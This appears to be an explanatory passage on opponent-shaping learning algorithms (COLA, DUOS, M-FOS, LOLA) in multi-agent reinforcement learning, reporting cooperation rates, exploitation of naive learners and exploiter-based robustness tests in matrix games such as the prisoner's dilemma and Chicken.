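In self-play, both copies of a rule are credited with the average of their two scores, so a rule does well if everyone gains when everyone uses it. COLA's consistency equations instead define the step that follows from a given partner's rule. A rule that works well for a pair of copies could still be easy for an outsider to exploit, which is one reason to train against exploiters too.

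In the prisoner's dilemma, two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% near the end. Pairs from different training runs behaved similarly, so the agents don't need a partner with an identical network. Against a naive learner, the same rule became exploitative. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

To check that this was shaping, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds at the end, so the changes in DUOS's policy over time had led it to cooperate in the original matches.

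Of the five methods that Lee and colleagues tested in self-play, DUOS had the best average score in all four games other than matching pennies. But in the Coin Game, its learned rule was almost the same as ordinary policy-gradient learning, so its score there is not evidence of shaping.

COLA was not in the tournament, though a different method with a similar name, COALA-PG, was. Lee and colleagues distinguish COLA from DUOS by their aims. COLA fits a pair of update functions to a consistency equation for one game, while DUOS trains one agent's rule to maximize that agent's lifetime return against a population of partners.

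Agents that did well against copies of themselves did not always do well against other shapers. Lee and colleagues tested DUOS in Chicken with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Two DUOS agents averaged 2.92 per round, close to the 3 for mutual swerving. Against M-FOS, which had trained on naive learners and kept going straight, DUOS averaged 0.11 because it didn't swerve either. A version of DUOS trained on Chicken did swerve and averaged 0.98, while M-FOS averaged 3.87.

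### What can replace the equation?

Researchers can compute COLA's consistency loss at any pair of policies without playing a match. M-FOS and DUOS have no comparable loss because they make no explicit forecast of the partner's step, so researchers can test them only by having them play with partners.

The most demanding test of this kind is to freeze an agent and train a new opponent to exploit it, as Lee and colleagues did with DUOS. In the prisoner's dilemma, the new opponent scored 0.078 more per round than tit-for-tat would have scored against the same frozen agent. In matching pennies, it scored 0.144 more than a player who chose at random. Training the agent against earlier exploiters had reduced the margin in matching pennies from 0.376 but made no clear difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

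Such a test can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out, because a better search might find one. For example, second-order LOLA had gained no advantage over LOLA, and when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train M-FOS against LOLA, the two drew, at −1.03 and −1.02 per round. Evolutionary search on the same problem then found a strategy that gave M-FOS −0.73 and LOLA −2.09.

Dropping the equation doesn't necessarily save computation either. COLA needed 960,000 pairs of policies to learn its rule for Tandem. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS in self-play on the prisoner's dilemma using 1,024 updates, each based on 4,096 lifetimes of 100 matches, or about 420 million matches for each learner. The advantage of M-FOS and its successors is that they can work from records of play when the policies are neural networks, as in the Coin Game, to which nobody has yet applied COLA.

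None of these experiments compares COLA directly with a method that learns from its co-players. The closest comparison is in the prisoner's dilemma, where pairs of COLA, M-FOS and DUOS agents all come close to full cooperation. A more informative test would pair agents from separate training runs, including COLA agents that learned different consistent rules. DUOS has passed a version of this test in the prisoner's dilemma, but Willi and colleagues tested COLA only with partners that had trained together.
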